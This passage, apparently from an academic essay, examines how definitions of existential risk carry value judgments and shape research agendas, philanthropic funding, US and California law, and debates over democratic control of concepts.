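The philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls statements of this sort "mixed claims". In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), she defines a mixed claim as an empirical claim about a causal or statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgment. For example, researchers can test whether long commutes reduce well-being, but only after deciding whether well-being means pleasure, satisfaction with life, or something else, and this decision is partly about what is good for people.

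The claim that engineered pathogens are more likely than asteroids to cause an existential catastrophe depends on both facts and values. So does Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* that there is about a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. That figure includes unrecoverable collapses and dystopias as well as extinction. Two people could agree with Ord about the probability of every possible future and still reach different totals, because they disagree about which futures are bad enough to include.

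Alexandrova thinks scientists can keep making mixed claims, because research on health or poverty would be hard to do without them. If researchers replaced "well-being" with a neutral term, they would often no longer be studying what people wanted to know about. She worries that researchers may impose values that the people they study would reject, or rely on values without noticing. She recommends that they make hidden value judgments explicit, check whether these are controversial, and if so consult the people concerned.

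Cremer and Kemp largely complain that the field imposes its values. Fischhoff's observations suggest that inattention to values is at least as common in work on risk. He thinks people mostly adopt the meaning of "risk" used by the discipline that first studied a hazard, without much thought about the alternatives. A reader who cites Bostrom's short definition without his classification is a better example of this inattention than Bostrom himself, whose 2013 article explicitly includes technological maturity in the classification.

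A researcher can remove the value judgment from a mixed claim by turning it into a conditional. For example, the researcher could write that if a permanent end to technological progress counts as an existential catastrophe, hazard C carries a 2% existential risk. Someone who thinks that end would be a fine outcome can accept this sentence. The method works well for one assumption, but a total such as Ord's would need a long list of them, covering every kind of collapse and dystopia. The researcher would also have to choose which conditionals were worth working out.

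### Whether counting only extinction avoids the problem

Cremer and Kemp would rather have scientists study extinction risk separately from questions about which futures are good. Whether any humans survive seems to be a plain biological fact. One test of whether a definition depends on values is whether people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether the event had happened. Such people would agree that humans were extinct if an asteroid had killed everybody. But someone who longs for a posthuman future and someone who dreads it could argue indefinitely about whether humanity had destroyed its potential if it stayed comfortable but stopped advancing.

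They might disagree, for example, if parents chose genetic changes for their children over many generations, until the resulting population could no longer have children with people like us. No member of *Homo sapiens* would be left, but nobody would have died early and every generation would have raised the next. Biologists sometimes call such a change pseudoextinction, because one species has disappeared by turning into another. Humans would be extinct on a strict biological definition, but not on Ord's broad use of "humanity", which includes our successors.

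Computer simulations of people make the choice harder. If only such simulations remained, a strict biologist would say that humans were extinct, while someone who thinks that minds matter and bodies don't would say that humanity had survived in another form. Biological evidence could show whether any *Homo sapiens* were alive, but not whether that is the right question to ask. Researchers could report both the chance that no *Homo sapiens* survive and the chance that neither they nor any successors do. Each estimate would be fairly free of values, although a researcher who wanted to count only worthy successors would have to decide what makes a successor worthy.

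The time span matters as well. Every species dies out eventually, so the probability of human extinction with no time limit is close to 100%. Suppose one hazard has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction this century and then disappears, while another has a 0.01% chance in every century. The first is ten times as dangerous over the next hundred years, but the second is ten times as dangerous over the next ten thousand, because its total chance grows to about 1%. A researcher who reports only the figure for this century has decided, perhaps for good practical reasons, to leave out most of the second hazard. The researcher can easily fix this by publishing a curve that gives the probability of extinction by each date.

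Extinction can also come about in very different ways. If everyone freely decided not to have children, humans would be just as extinct as after a nuclear war that killed everybody. An extinction-only definition groups the two together, while Slovic's view of risk would separate them because one is voluntary. Grouping them doesn't make them equally bad, though some people will find it absurd. A demographer can count all deaths without thinking that a murder and a peaceful death at ninety are morally alike.

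That reply also partly explains why the loss of the species counts when the loss of a people does not. Schuster and Woods's objection about genocide applies here too, but leaving genocide out of a category doesn't imply that it matters less, just as studying earthquakes doesn't imply that floods are unimportant. Even strict defenders of value-free science generally accept that values guide the choice of what to study, and ask only that values not affect the findings.

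The reply fails when extinction risk is used to rank dangers by importance. If a foundation or a ministry ranks dangers by their chance of ending the species, a danger that would destroy a hundred peoples and leave the rest of humanity alive scores zero. Whoever chose that scale needs a reason for counting only extinction. Two possible reasons, neither of them biological, are that only extinction ends every human project at once and that extinction prevents all future lives. The second reason brings back the disagreement between total utilitarians and their critics.

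An extinction-only definition avoids most of the dispute about what humanity's potential is. It still requires value judgments about who counts as a successor to humanity, how far ahead to look, and why extinction deserves special attention. Researchers can handle much of the first two by publishing separate estimates for different assumptions, but they can't answer the third that way.

### Reducing the values and disclosing the rest

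The same approach works for some of the outcomes that Bostrom and Ord add to extinction. "Technological progress ends forever" and "one government rules the world and nobody ever removes it" describe events in fairly neutral terms. Researchers could estimate the chance of each and leave readers to judge how bad it would be. But they could not combine the estimates into a total for existential risk without first deciding which outcomes belong in it. Removing the value judgment from the concept would therefore leave a list of separate risks instead of a single category.

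Even a list of risks requires someone to choose what to include. The National Academies mention a comparison of coal and nuclear power from the 1970s that left out the option of slowing growth in energy demand. Every figure in such a comparison could be correct, and readers would still miss an option that might have been better than either. A list of threats to humanity could likewise include a halt to technological development and omit the loss of a people, or the reverse. Researchers can explain their choices and critics can propose other items, but no list is so complete that they can avoid choosing.

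Disclosure also has limits, because people react to wording as well as content. Slovic describes an experiment by McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky in which participants imagined having lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. Some read what share of patients survived each treatment for various lengths of time, and others what share died. Although the two versions contained the same information, 18% chose radiation when the figures described survival and 44% when they described death. The effect was just as strong among physicians. A researcher who has stated every assumption behind hazard B must still decide whether to write that there is a 0.1% chance that everyone will be killed or a 99.9% chance that humanity will survive.

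## How definitions affect research agendas, funding and law

The second premise of the full argument is that the people who define existential risk gain power over others by defining it. If so, their definition should have changed which questions researchers study, which projects funders support, what experts tell governments, or what officials and legislators write.

Political scientists use "agenda-setting" to mean influence over which questions people consider, as distinct from how they decide them. In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), E. E. Schattschneider called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". He thought people who settle what a conflict is about also largely settle who takes part and who is likely to win.

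Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz developed the idea in *Two Faces of Power* (1962). They argued that measuring power by who wins contested decisions, as many of their colleagues did, misses people who keep an issue from coming up for a decision. They imagine a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then sits through it in silence, so the minutes show no dispute. He may fear that his colleagues will think him disloyal, or expect to be the only one who objects.

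The power to keep an issue off the agenda is hard to prove, because the minutes of a meeting would look the same if everyone had been happy with the existing policy. Similarly, if nobody in a field studies a topic, the field's definition may have excluded it, or researchers may have found it unpromising.

### What researchers study

Cremer and Kemp use citation counts to show how dominant Bostrom's approach is. On 10 May 2021, Google Scholar listed 1,046 citations for his 2002 and 2013 papers combined. They compare this with 24 citations for a 2018 article by Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas, which considers humanity's vulnerability and exposure to dangers as well as the dangers themselves.

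Cremer and Kemp call the comparison of citation counts imperfect, and the raw figures exaggerate the gap. Bostrom's papers had been out for about 19 and 8 years and averaged roughly 39 citations per paper per year. The 2018 article was about three years old and averaged 8. Adjusting for age reduces the ratio from 44:1 to about 5:1. Citation counts also don't distinguish papers that adopt a definition from those that criticize it.

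The questions researchers ask are better evidence of how definitions affect research. Cremer and Kemp report that some publications without peer review, including a Google Doc, have concluded that climate change is not an existential risk. They think researchers should ask how much a process adds to the overall likelihood of extinction, instead of whether any single hazard is an existential risk, because a hazard that could never kill everyone can still make extinction more likely by weakening societies before a war or a pandemic.

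Toby Ord focuses on supervolcanoes, but a smaller eruption could also be catastrophic if it damaged vulnerable infrastructure. A researcher who must show that a hazard could be existential by itself has a reason to study only the largest eruptions.

This is a plausible example of a definition setting an agenda, but the agenda narrows because researchers test hazards one at a time against a very high threshold, not because of Bostrom's views about posthuman life. Researchers who adopted the extinction-only definition and asked whether each volcano could kill everyone would also ignore the smaller eruptions.

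### What funders pay for

The field had little money at first. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, found in an early survey that the two largest groups working broadly on global catastrophic risks were the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, each with an annual budget of about $1.1 million.

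Cremer and Kemp report that by 1 December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given over $37 million to projects on global catastrophic risks, $99 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $196 million to work on potential risks from AI. They add that not all of the AI grants concerned existential risk.

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that the organization directed over $1 billion that year across all its causes. Coefficient Giving's page *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* now gives a total of over $260 million for that fund. Its page *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* gives a total of over $400 million for a fund that covers work outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity funds. The $400 million total isn't directly comparable with the $37 million from 2021, since the fund also pays for career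 support and for projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement.

Totals for AI are harder to find. A March 2026 copy of Coefficient's AI fund page on Longterm Wiki lists over 480 grants but no total. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a forum digest for grant seekers, estimates from public records that Coefficient gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and expects $1 billion in 2026. The 2025 estimate includes grants from the opportunities fund, so adding these figures together would count some money twice. The next largest funder in the digest, Longview Philanthropy, directed about $60 million in 2025.

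When one organization provides this much of a field's money, its choice of topics matters a great deal. But Coefficient Giving doesn't use Bostrom's definition in its public criteria. It describes a global catastrophic risk as one that "could cause severe or even irreversible harm to humans on a global scale", and gives the example of a pandemic that collapses the world economy, which humanity could recover from. Longview uses the same category in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, an appeal for its pooled fund, where it says it generally investigates a project's impact on global catastrophic risks.

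The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn finances, comes closer to Bostrom's definition. The *AI safety funder bulletin* describes the fund's purpose as supporting "the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life". The fund gave about $35 million in 2025, less than a tenth of the estimate for Coefficient.

Grantmakers' published criteria may differ from their reasons for funding projects. Cremer and Kemp point out that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, strongly echoes the techno-utopian approach in his essays. A grantmaker could publish a broad criterion about harm and still favour projects because of the enormous value a posthuman future might hold. Outsiders can't tell which consideration decided a grant unless they see the notes of the people who approved it.

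### The fear of losing grants

When Cremer and Kemp released their paper in 2021, Cremer wrote that senior scholars in the field had privately warned them that anyone who criticized central figures in effective altruism might be unable to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. She also said that some people had tried to stop the paper from being published, largely for fear of offending funders. She added that she and Kemp did not know whether these concerns were warranted.

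William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, replied publicly that he was sorry to hear about their experience. He said he was excited to fund in-depth criticism of effective altruism and longtermism, and invited people interested in doing this work to contact him.

Like Bachrach and Baratz's silent professor, the scholars in Cremer's account had a reason to keep quiet if they expected funders to punish critics, even if no funder would have done so. Her report is therefore compatible with MacAskill's offer and with funders who welcome criticism. It would help to know whether critics later received fewer grants than similar scholars who said nothing.

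Cremer's account is evidence about the power of donors. If the same few donors supported a field that studied only extinction, its members might be just as nervous about offending them. The wording of a definition would matter here only if scholars avoided challenging it because they thought funders were attached to it. Her account makes that plausible, since she says the funders shared the outlook the paper criticized.

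### What experts advise

Cremer and Kemp cite the Centre for Long-Term Resilience as an example of how the field's ideas reach governments. This think tank passes on advice from prominent existential risk scholars to the British government. Its report *Future Proof* repeated a recommendation from Ord's *The Precipice* to support research on aligned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad, human-level abilities that acts as people intend. Cremer and Kemp object that Ord recommends this research instead of delaying, stopping or democratically controlling the development of AI, even though he considers AI the largest source of existential risk this century.

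The definition alone can't explain this advice. A thirty-year delay would leave nearly all of humanity's long-term potential intact, and if AI is as dangerous as Ord believes, a delay might well protect it. Only a permanent halt would clearly count as a catastrophe on Bostrom's 2013 list. An adviser who prefers safety research to a delay also needs a view about the downsides of each or about whether a delay is achievable. Cremer and Kemp suspect this view is technological determinism, the belief that powerful technologies will arrive whatever people decide. Someone who defined existential risk purely as extinction could also hold that belief.

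### What officials and legislators wrote

Cremer and Kemp also cite *Our Common Agenda*, a 2021 report by the UN Secretary-General, as evidence of the field's growing influence, because it refers to existential risks. But the Secretary-General called for an effort to better define and identify extreme, catastrophic and existential risks, rather than adopting Bostrom's definition. He also said that the world could not wait for agreement on definitions before acting.

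The US Congress defined existential risk in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law in December 2022 as part of a larger defence bill. The definition, now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*), is "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". The word "potential" remains, but here it means only "possibility", not the good futures that humanity might lose. Neither a permanent dictatorship nor a billion peaceful years without new technology would pose an existential risk under this definition.

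The Act also defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The bill that senators introduced in June 2022 also covered events that could "destroy" civilization (ProPublica, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*, 2022). Dropping that word probably changed little, since destroying civilization would also harm it. The remaining words still require a value judgment about what sets civilization back. A transhumanist, for example, might say that ending technological progress does.

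The U.S. Code also defines "global catastrophic and existential threats", with a lower threshold than the name suggests. The definition includes threats that may cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure", even if the damage is not worldwide. Its examples are severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and threats from emerging technologies. Neither technological stagnation nor a stable tyranny is on the list.

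California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, departs even further from the philosophers' definitions. The text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of behaviour by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

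Some definitions of global catastrophic risk require the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, which is 16 million times California's threshold. That threshold fell while legislators were working on the bill, from more than 100 people in an earlier analysis for the California State Assembly to 50 in a later one.

| Text | Term | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Common Agenda*, UN, 2021 | Existential risk | None | Proposals to governments |
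| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, US, 2022 | Existential risk | Human extinction | Guides the federal assessment |
| Same Act | Global catastrophic risk | Significant harm or setback to civilization worldwide | Federal assessment, with a report to Congress every ten years |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Duties for AI developers, with civil penalties |

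Of these definitions, California's affects private parties most directly. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, as state law defines them, and send the state summaries of some of their assessments.

Experts influenced the law. The legislators credit a state working group on AI policy in their findings, and AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes the bill as an attempt to write that group's recommendations into law. But none of these texts uses the loss of humanity's long-term potential as a legal test.

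A statute can also influence which definition experts use. In their assessment under the federal Act, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) at the research institute RAND explain existential risk as the risk of human extinction, as Congress had. A RAND researcher who preferred Ord's definition would still have had to answer the question Congress asked.

Someone who believes the second premise could reply that the field succeeded in the more important way. Asteroids, pandemics and AI have different causes, and governments usually assign them to different departments. Congress put them in one category and ordered officials to assess them together, as existential risk scholars had long done. This would be agenda-setting in Schattschneider's sense, even though Congress left out the part of Bostrom's definition that critics find most objectionable. Criticism of his views about posthuman life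 would then not apply to the law, so critics would have to explain what is wrong with the category itself.

### A definition with a measurable effect

The effect of a new definition is much easier to measure for AIDS. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) defines which patients health departments should report as AIDS cases. Before 1993, a person with HIV generally counted only after developing an illness on the CDC's list. From January 1993, the CDC also counted adults and adolescents with HIV who had fewer than 200 CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, per microlitre of blood. It also added pulmonary tuberculosis, recurrent pneumonia and invasive cervical cancer to the list.

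In an update published in March 1994, the CDC gave these figures for adults and adolescents:

| Cases reported | 1992 | 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Under the earlier criteria | 49,106 | 48,068 |
| Only under the new criteria | – | 55,432 |
| Total | 49,106 | 103,500 |

The total more than doubled, while the number of cases that met the earlier criteria fell by about 2%, so the jump came from the new definition rather than a sudden wave of infections. Many of the 55,432 people it added would have developed a listed illness later and been counted then, which means the change partly moved cases from future years into 1993.

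These counts affected funding. Under the Ryan White CARE Act of 1990, which funds HIV care, a metropolitan area could qualify for emergency grants once it had more than 2,000 reported AIDS cases in total. Case counts also helped determine how officials divided funds between areas. A wider definition of AIDS could qualify a city sooner, or increase its share, even with no new infections. It didn't by itself increase the amount Congress made available, so a larger share for one city could mean a smaller share for another.

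Patients and activists had complained that the earlier list reflected illnesses seen in gay men and overlooked those of women and people who injected drugs. The Social Security Administration had relied on the CDC's definition in deciding who could get disability benefits, so some very ill women with HIV had trouble qualifying. The CDC at first proposed adding only the CD4 count, and included the three illnesses after objections.

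The AIDS case shows that a technical definition can redistribute money and care. The effect was so large and easy to measure because the change took effect on a known date, health departments recorded which criteria each patient met, and a law tied the count to funding. Existential risk has none of these features. Nobody counts cases of it, and no formula allocates grants based on Bostrom's definition.

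### Whether the definition caused the spending

Without such a formula, the growth in funding has several possible explanations. Grantmakers may have adopted Bostrom's concept and changed their priorities to match, or they may have already had those priorities and liked a definition that fitted them.

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* offers some evidence that the priorities came first. The organization's staff thought that relatively few people working on AI governance shared their focus on transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. They made grants partly to find and support capable people who cared about its long-term effects. A funder that does this helps decide who will be in the field, rather than just responding to what the field considers important. But the staff might have acquired their focus from Bostrom's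 work, so this evidence doesn't rule out his earlier influence.

Some hazards would also attract money under nearly any definition. Coefficient Giving introduces its biosecurity work by noting that COVID-19 caused tens of millions of excess deaths over five years. Someone who only wanted to minimize expected deaths could support that work. An engineered pandemic could kill a tenth of humanity or, conceivably, everyone, so it may score high on measures that rank other dangers differently. Events also affect funding. Berger expects the AI boom to bring a surge of new philanthropy, which has more to do with the wealth and alarm that AI creates than with anyone's definition.

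Even if funders chose the definition because it suited them, it could still have effects of its own. If an employer writes a job advertisement to fit a candidate he already prefers, the advertisement may still discourage other people from applying. Similarly, a scholar who studies the loss of peoples, as Schuster and Woods want, might look at a fund for existential risk and conclude that there is no point in sending a proposal.

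Researchers could separate these explanations by looking at spending on the hazards on which the definitions disagree. A funder guided by concern for humanity's potential should spend noticeable sums on preventing permanent stagnation or stable tyranny, and little on disasters that would kill many millions but allow a full recovery. A funder guided by expected deaths should do the reverse. Large grants for work on engineered pandemics don't help separate the explanations, because both predict them.

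The replacement of the Long-Term Future Fund offers another way to check whether a fund's stated purpose affects what it supports. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports that the old fund, which had made over 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017, is closing. EA Funds' page *Transformative AI Fund* describes the new fund's focus as global catastrophic risks from advanced AI. If the new fund supports much the same projects as the old one did in its last years, the change of wording probably mattered little. A large difference would be harder to interpret, because a new team is also taking over.

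To test whether the definition affects funding decisions, researchers could give experienced grantmakers the same set of proposals and randomly assign them instructions that use Bostrom's definition, an extinction-only definition or a threshold based on deaths. Different rankings across the groups would show that wording alone can change decisions. Similar rankings would suggest that grantmakers mostly follow their existing priorities, though they wouldn't reveal which proposals people never wrote because the field's definition discouraged them.

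## The reply that proposing a concept is not making policy

The third premise of the full argument is that the power the definition gives its authors needs democratic authorization. A defender can reply that Bostrom, Ord and their colleagues only proposed a concept, which everyone else was free to accept or reject, and made no policy. This reply has four versions, which appeal to academic freedom, the authority of elected bodies, limits on what governments may do, and the danger of letting anyone control other people's concepts.

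### A proposed definition binds nobody

Philosophers routinely propose definitions without asking the public first. Academic freedom protects this practice, and it would be worth little if it covered only definitions without moral content.

Greaves presents her survey of definitions as a set of options. She judges each one by how useful it would be to people discussing the worst that new technologies could do, and she often adds that her argument for preferring one to another isn't conclusive. In one of her test cases, a dictatorship takes over the world with the help of advanced AI. Only its inner circle knows that nobody will ever be able to remove it, so everyone else reasonably keeps hoping until they discover the truth. The takeover was an existential catastrophe, but it is less clear whether the discovery was one too.

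A numerical example shows why the wording matters. Suppose that before the discovery people gave the regime a 20% chance of being permanent, and that the future is worth 100 if it falls and 0 if it lasts. The expected value of the future is then 80, and it drops to 0 once people learn that the regime is permanent. A definition that compares expected value before and after learning of an event therefore counts the discovery as a catastrophe. Greaves prefers a definition based on what the event itself would bring about. The discovery doesn't affect how long the regime will last, so on her definition the expected value stays at 80 and the discovery is bad news but not a catastrophe.

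Voters do not need to decide between the definitions, because anyone who prefers the other one can use it. Greaves sees no sign that doing so would misdirect resources.

Other choices on her menu depend on contested values. Greaves says her benchmark, premature extinction, picks out very bad events only if such extinction is enormously bad. Some people deny this, for example because of the harm humans do to other species. She says they would need a different benchmark and leaves open what it should be. A reader who disagrees with her about extinction can therefore see where to depart from her definition and do so without losing anything.

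Cremer and Kemp object that scholars in the field seek influence and have gained some. Their clearest example is Bostrom's 2019 article on the vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some future invention might destroy civilization by default. The article does more than explore this idea. It has a box headed "Policy Implications" and, according to Cremer and Kemp, recommends real-time surveillance of the whole world as a requirement for dealing with such inventions, in some scenarios before they exist.

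That defeats the claim that the field's scholars have no interest in power, but it doesn't show that they needed permission to write. An economist may define unemployment in a journal and then campaign for public works, and her campaign doesn't turn the definition into a law. Academic freedom protects her from punishment for both, but it doesn't oblige any minister to listen to her. If Bostrom's proposal for surveillance is alarming, the public needs protection against a government that might adopt it, and would need it just as much if he had never defined existential risk.

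### Experts supply concepts and elected bodies decide

Another version of the reply relies on a division of labour that governments already use. The best-known statement of that division is *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), a National Academy of Sciences report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Assessment, Risk Management* credits the Council with the first formal description of the process for health risks and says that people around the world have endorsed it.

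The Council distinguished research, risk assessment and risk management. Researchers collect data about, say, a solvent. Assessors use the data to estimate how much harm the solvent does at various doses, how many people encounter it, and how many of them will fall ill. Managers decide whether to ban it, restrict it or leave it alone, weighing the estimate against costs, the law and public opinion. The Council wanted agencies to keep assessment and management distinct in their thinking, but did not want them to create separate organizations for them.

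In *Rational Deliberation among Experts and Citizens* (2012), the political philosopher Thomas Christiano defends this kind of arrangement on democratic grounds. He argues that citizens should choose their society's basic aims, while experts and officials work out how to achieve them. Citizens then remain in charge even if they can't follow the technical arguments, much as someone who hires an architect can decide what the house is for without calculating the load on a beam.

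On this view, existential risk researchers supply concepts and estimates, and legislatures decide what to do with them. The US Congress, for example, adopted a definition that covers only extinction and leaves out the loss of humanity's potential.

The Council itself later explained why the decision may not stay as open as this suggests. The National Academies' *Judgment in the Risk Decision Process*, a chapter of the Council's 1996 report on risk, argues that whoever formulates a problem also affects which options and harms anyone will consider. The chapter describes a dispute in Chester, Pennsylvania, a city of about 40,000 people, many of them low-income African Americans. Chester already had two oil refineries, a trash incinerator and several other hazardous sites when someone proposed a plant to decontaminate soil. The state's environmental agency planned to estimate how much the new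 plant would add to residents' health risks.

Community representatives objected that Chester already had more than its share of pollution. An estimate for one plant, however accurate, could not address that complaint. The regional office of the federal Environmental Protection Agency then agreed to assess all of the city's pollution together. Such an assessment could examine how the hazards interact, whether existing exposures had weakened residents' health, and how the city compared with richer communities nearby.

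California's campaign against the Mediterranean fruit fly shows the same effect on the choice of remedies. State officials assumed that the flies had recently arrived on infested fruit, and that spraying wherever people saw them would therefore eliminate them. So the debate was mostly about whether the spray, malathion, endangered residents. Some critics believed that the flies were already breeding in California. If the critics were right, spraying could not eradicate the flies, and the state should have been comparing malathion with biological pest control. Officials who received only a careful study of malathion would have missed that comparison.

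A legislature that asks how to develop advanced AI safely could likewise get excellent advice without comparing development with a long delay. This problem is more serious under Christiano's division of labour, which leaves aims to citizens, because what humanity's potential consists of is a question about aims. An adviser who assumes that humanity should reach technological maturity, and then presents ways to get there, has answered that question for them.

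The residents of Chester needed someone to ask a different question about their city, and they got this by objecting before the decision, without having to authorize the word "risk". The National Academies similarly recommend that agencies find out which options and harms matter to the people affected before they begin the analysis. Legislators could apply this to existential risk by inviting people with different aims to help write the questions, while philosophers continued to define the term however they liked.

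### Asking governments for less than longtermism implies

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply the democratic limit to policy. They are sympathetic to efforts to protect the far future, but they think one prominent longtermist argument would justify too much. If the future could contain vastly more people than the present, even a tiny reduction in existential risk might justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They conclude that a democratic government cannot base its policy on this argument, because its citizens would not accept those sacrifices.

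They recommend that longtermists ask governments to apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, which they argue already supports far more spending on preventing catastrophes. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a programme reduces the chance of a disaster that would kill all 330 million people in a country by 0.1 percentage points. On average, it saves 330,000 lives. If the government is willing to spend $10 million to prevent one death, the programme is worth up to $3.3 trillion, even if future generations count for nothing.

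Shulman and Thornley also allow for extra spending on humanity's long-term future, as far as citizens are willing to pay for it. They expect such a policy to reduce existential risk almost as much as one based on strong longtermism would.

Their proposal would remove most of the disputed part of the definition from government decisions. If technological progress ended permanently but nobody died, governments would consider only the effects on living citizens and what those citizens would pay to avoid it. Bostrom could still call it an existential catastrophe, but taxpayers who disagreed would not have to fund policies based on his view.

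But limiting the reasons for a policy doesn't limit how people choose which policies to analyse. An adviser could choose dangers for their effect on the far future, then submit an ordinary cost-benefit study of each. The studies might all be sound, while dangers that matter more to other citizens went unstudied. Cost-benefit analysis also requires value judgments, such as the $10 million in the example, and most citizens have never voted on that figure.

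These are reasons to publish how advisers choose their subjects and to let other people nominate some. They don't undermine Shulman and Thornley's central point that someone can hold an unpopular view about the future and still accept that a government needs reasons its citizens share. But longtermists would have to impose this restraint on themselves. An official persuaded by the more demanding argument could still act on it unless legislators or voters stopped him.

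### The danger of controlling other people's concepts

In *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, Queloz and Bieber (2021) think a liberal democracy should want it to be hard for philosophers to get people to use the new concepts they design. Philosophers who design concepts often complain about this difficulty.

Queloz and Bieber point out that a society could make it much easier. Doctors need to mean the same thing by the name of a disease, so the World Health Organization publishes an international classification of diseases and revises it regularly. Lawyers have to work with the concepts that courts and legislatures have laid down. A government could try to extend this control to the whole of life by creating what they call a Ministry of Conceptual Engineering. They give two arguments against doing so.

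The liberal argument comes from the political theorist Judith Shklar, who thought the main task of a liberal society is to protect the weak from abuse by the powerful. A ministry with the power to improve everyone's concepts could also use it to corrupt them, and nobody can be sure who will run the ministry in twenty years. Queloz and Bieber cite Victor Klemperer's account of Nazi Germany, where newspapers, radio and schoolbooks used the word "heroism" almost exclusively for military bravery. After the war, young people still thought of heroism that way without noticing. We should therefore give institutions only as much power over concepts as we would risk letting the wrong people have.

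This argument allows that some existing concepts may already be oppressive. A reformer might want a strong ministry to replace them. Queloz and Bieber reply that people who are already powerful, and who often benefit from those concepts, would probably capture the ministry.

According to the democratic argument, a government is democratic only if the people it governs can refuse their consent, and they use concepts such as legitimacy to decide whether to refuse. If the ministry got everyone to use a concept of legitimacy designed to fit the present government, people would approve of the government. But their approval would no longer restrain it, because the government would have produced that approval itself.

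Even if an elected assembly voted on every change of meaning, the problem would remain. The changes it approved this year would affect how voters think at the next election, including how they judge the assembly. Over time, the votes would become less independent of the power they were supposed to control.

Queloz and Bieber accept control over concepts in some areas, subject to three checks. The control should apply only within a limited domain, as it does in medical classification. Those who change a concept should say openly that they are proposing something new and give their reasons. They should also be accountable, for instance because members of a professional body can vote them out. The checks support one another, since people outside the domain can judge those in charge without relying on the controlled concepts.

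The accusation against existential risk researchers can also be made against requiring approval. If every definition with political effects needed approval in advance, somebody would have to run the approval process and stop people from using rejected definitions. Even a fully democratic body would then have a power that Queloz and Bieber consider dangerous, and much more power than a philosopher who can only persuade.

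Their argument is less reassuring for a field that relies on a few large donors. Following Shklar, they worry about all kinds of powerful people, including private actors and people with ideological influence. Nobody forces a young researcher to adopt Bostrom's concept, but if most jobs in the field depended on it, she might have almost as little choice as if she were forced.

In 2024 the philosopher Christian Nimtz objected that Queloz and Bieber draw a general conclusion from one method of changing concepts, control from above. Concepts can also spread through social norms. In his account, people often follow a rule about language because others whose judgment they respect follow it and think everyone should. For instance, we use the word "fish" as biologists do without checking their reasons.

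Nimtz describes how a reformer could use this. The reformer finds a group that many speakers already trust, or could come to trust, and convinces its members that the new meaning is better. She then persuades other speakers that the group is worth following on this subject and has good reasons for its view. She relies on argument throughout, without government involvement. Nimtz thinks this could work well without seriously threatening democracy.

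Nimtz also describes a group of like-minded people who declare themselves the authorities on a word, treat any other use as intolerable, and threaten dissenters with public disgrace. These tactics also work without a government ministry, and may work better than persuasion, but he considers them incompatible with liberal and democratic standards.

Nimtz is right that spreading a concept effectively doesn't have to be undemocratic. But his view is closer to Queloz and Bieber's than his criticism suggests. They want to keep conceptual change difficult by making reformers persuade people, and he also recommends persuasion. They also present control as a matter of degree and leave the question of how much is acceptable to politics.

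Existential risk studies has never had a ministry, so his two procedures are more useful than that image for judging the field. Bostrom's definition could have spread through both at once. Researchers who adopted it because they trusted Oxford philosophers, and who could have asked for the reasons, were taking part in something like the persuasive procedure. Those who kept quiet about their doubts because they feared for their grants, as Cremer said some did, were closer to the coercive one.

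### Whether a concept deserves acceptance

Democratic authorization is one kind of authority. In *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, Queloz (2022) asks about another kind, namely why we should let a newly proposed concept guide what we think and do.

Queloz distinguishes engaged from disengaged use of a concept, with an example from the philosopher Adrian Moore. Someone who isn't Jewish can understand what the Sabbath requires and use the concept in a disengaged way, to explain her neighbour's behaviour. Her neighbour, who stops work because it is the Sabbath, uses it in an engaged way. A concept has authority for us, in his sense, to the extent that we have reason to use it as the neighbour does.

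Precision and consistency don't always give people a reason to adopt a new concept. Queloz discusses Ronald Dworkin's proposal to define liberty so that it can never conflict with equality. Bernard Williams replied that people cared about liberty because they didn't want to be in someone else's power. Protecting them from that can conflict with making them equal, and a tidier definition would only hide the conflict. Queloz concludes that a new concept has to serve concerns people already have, and that nobody can redirect those concerns just by redefining a word.

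By this standard, "existential risk" can have authority for one person and not for another. Someone who hopes humanity will spread through the galaxy has reason to use a concept that groups a permanent plateau with extinction, because either would prevent that. Someone who mainly wants her grandchildren to live in peace has a use for "extinction risk", but perhaps none for a category that includes a peaceful future without new inventions. She can still learn what Bostrom means and follow his arguments in the disengaged way.

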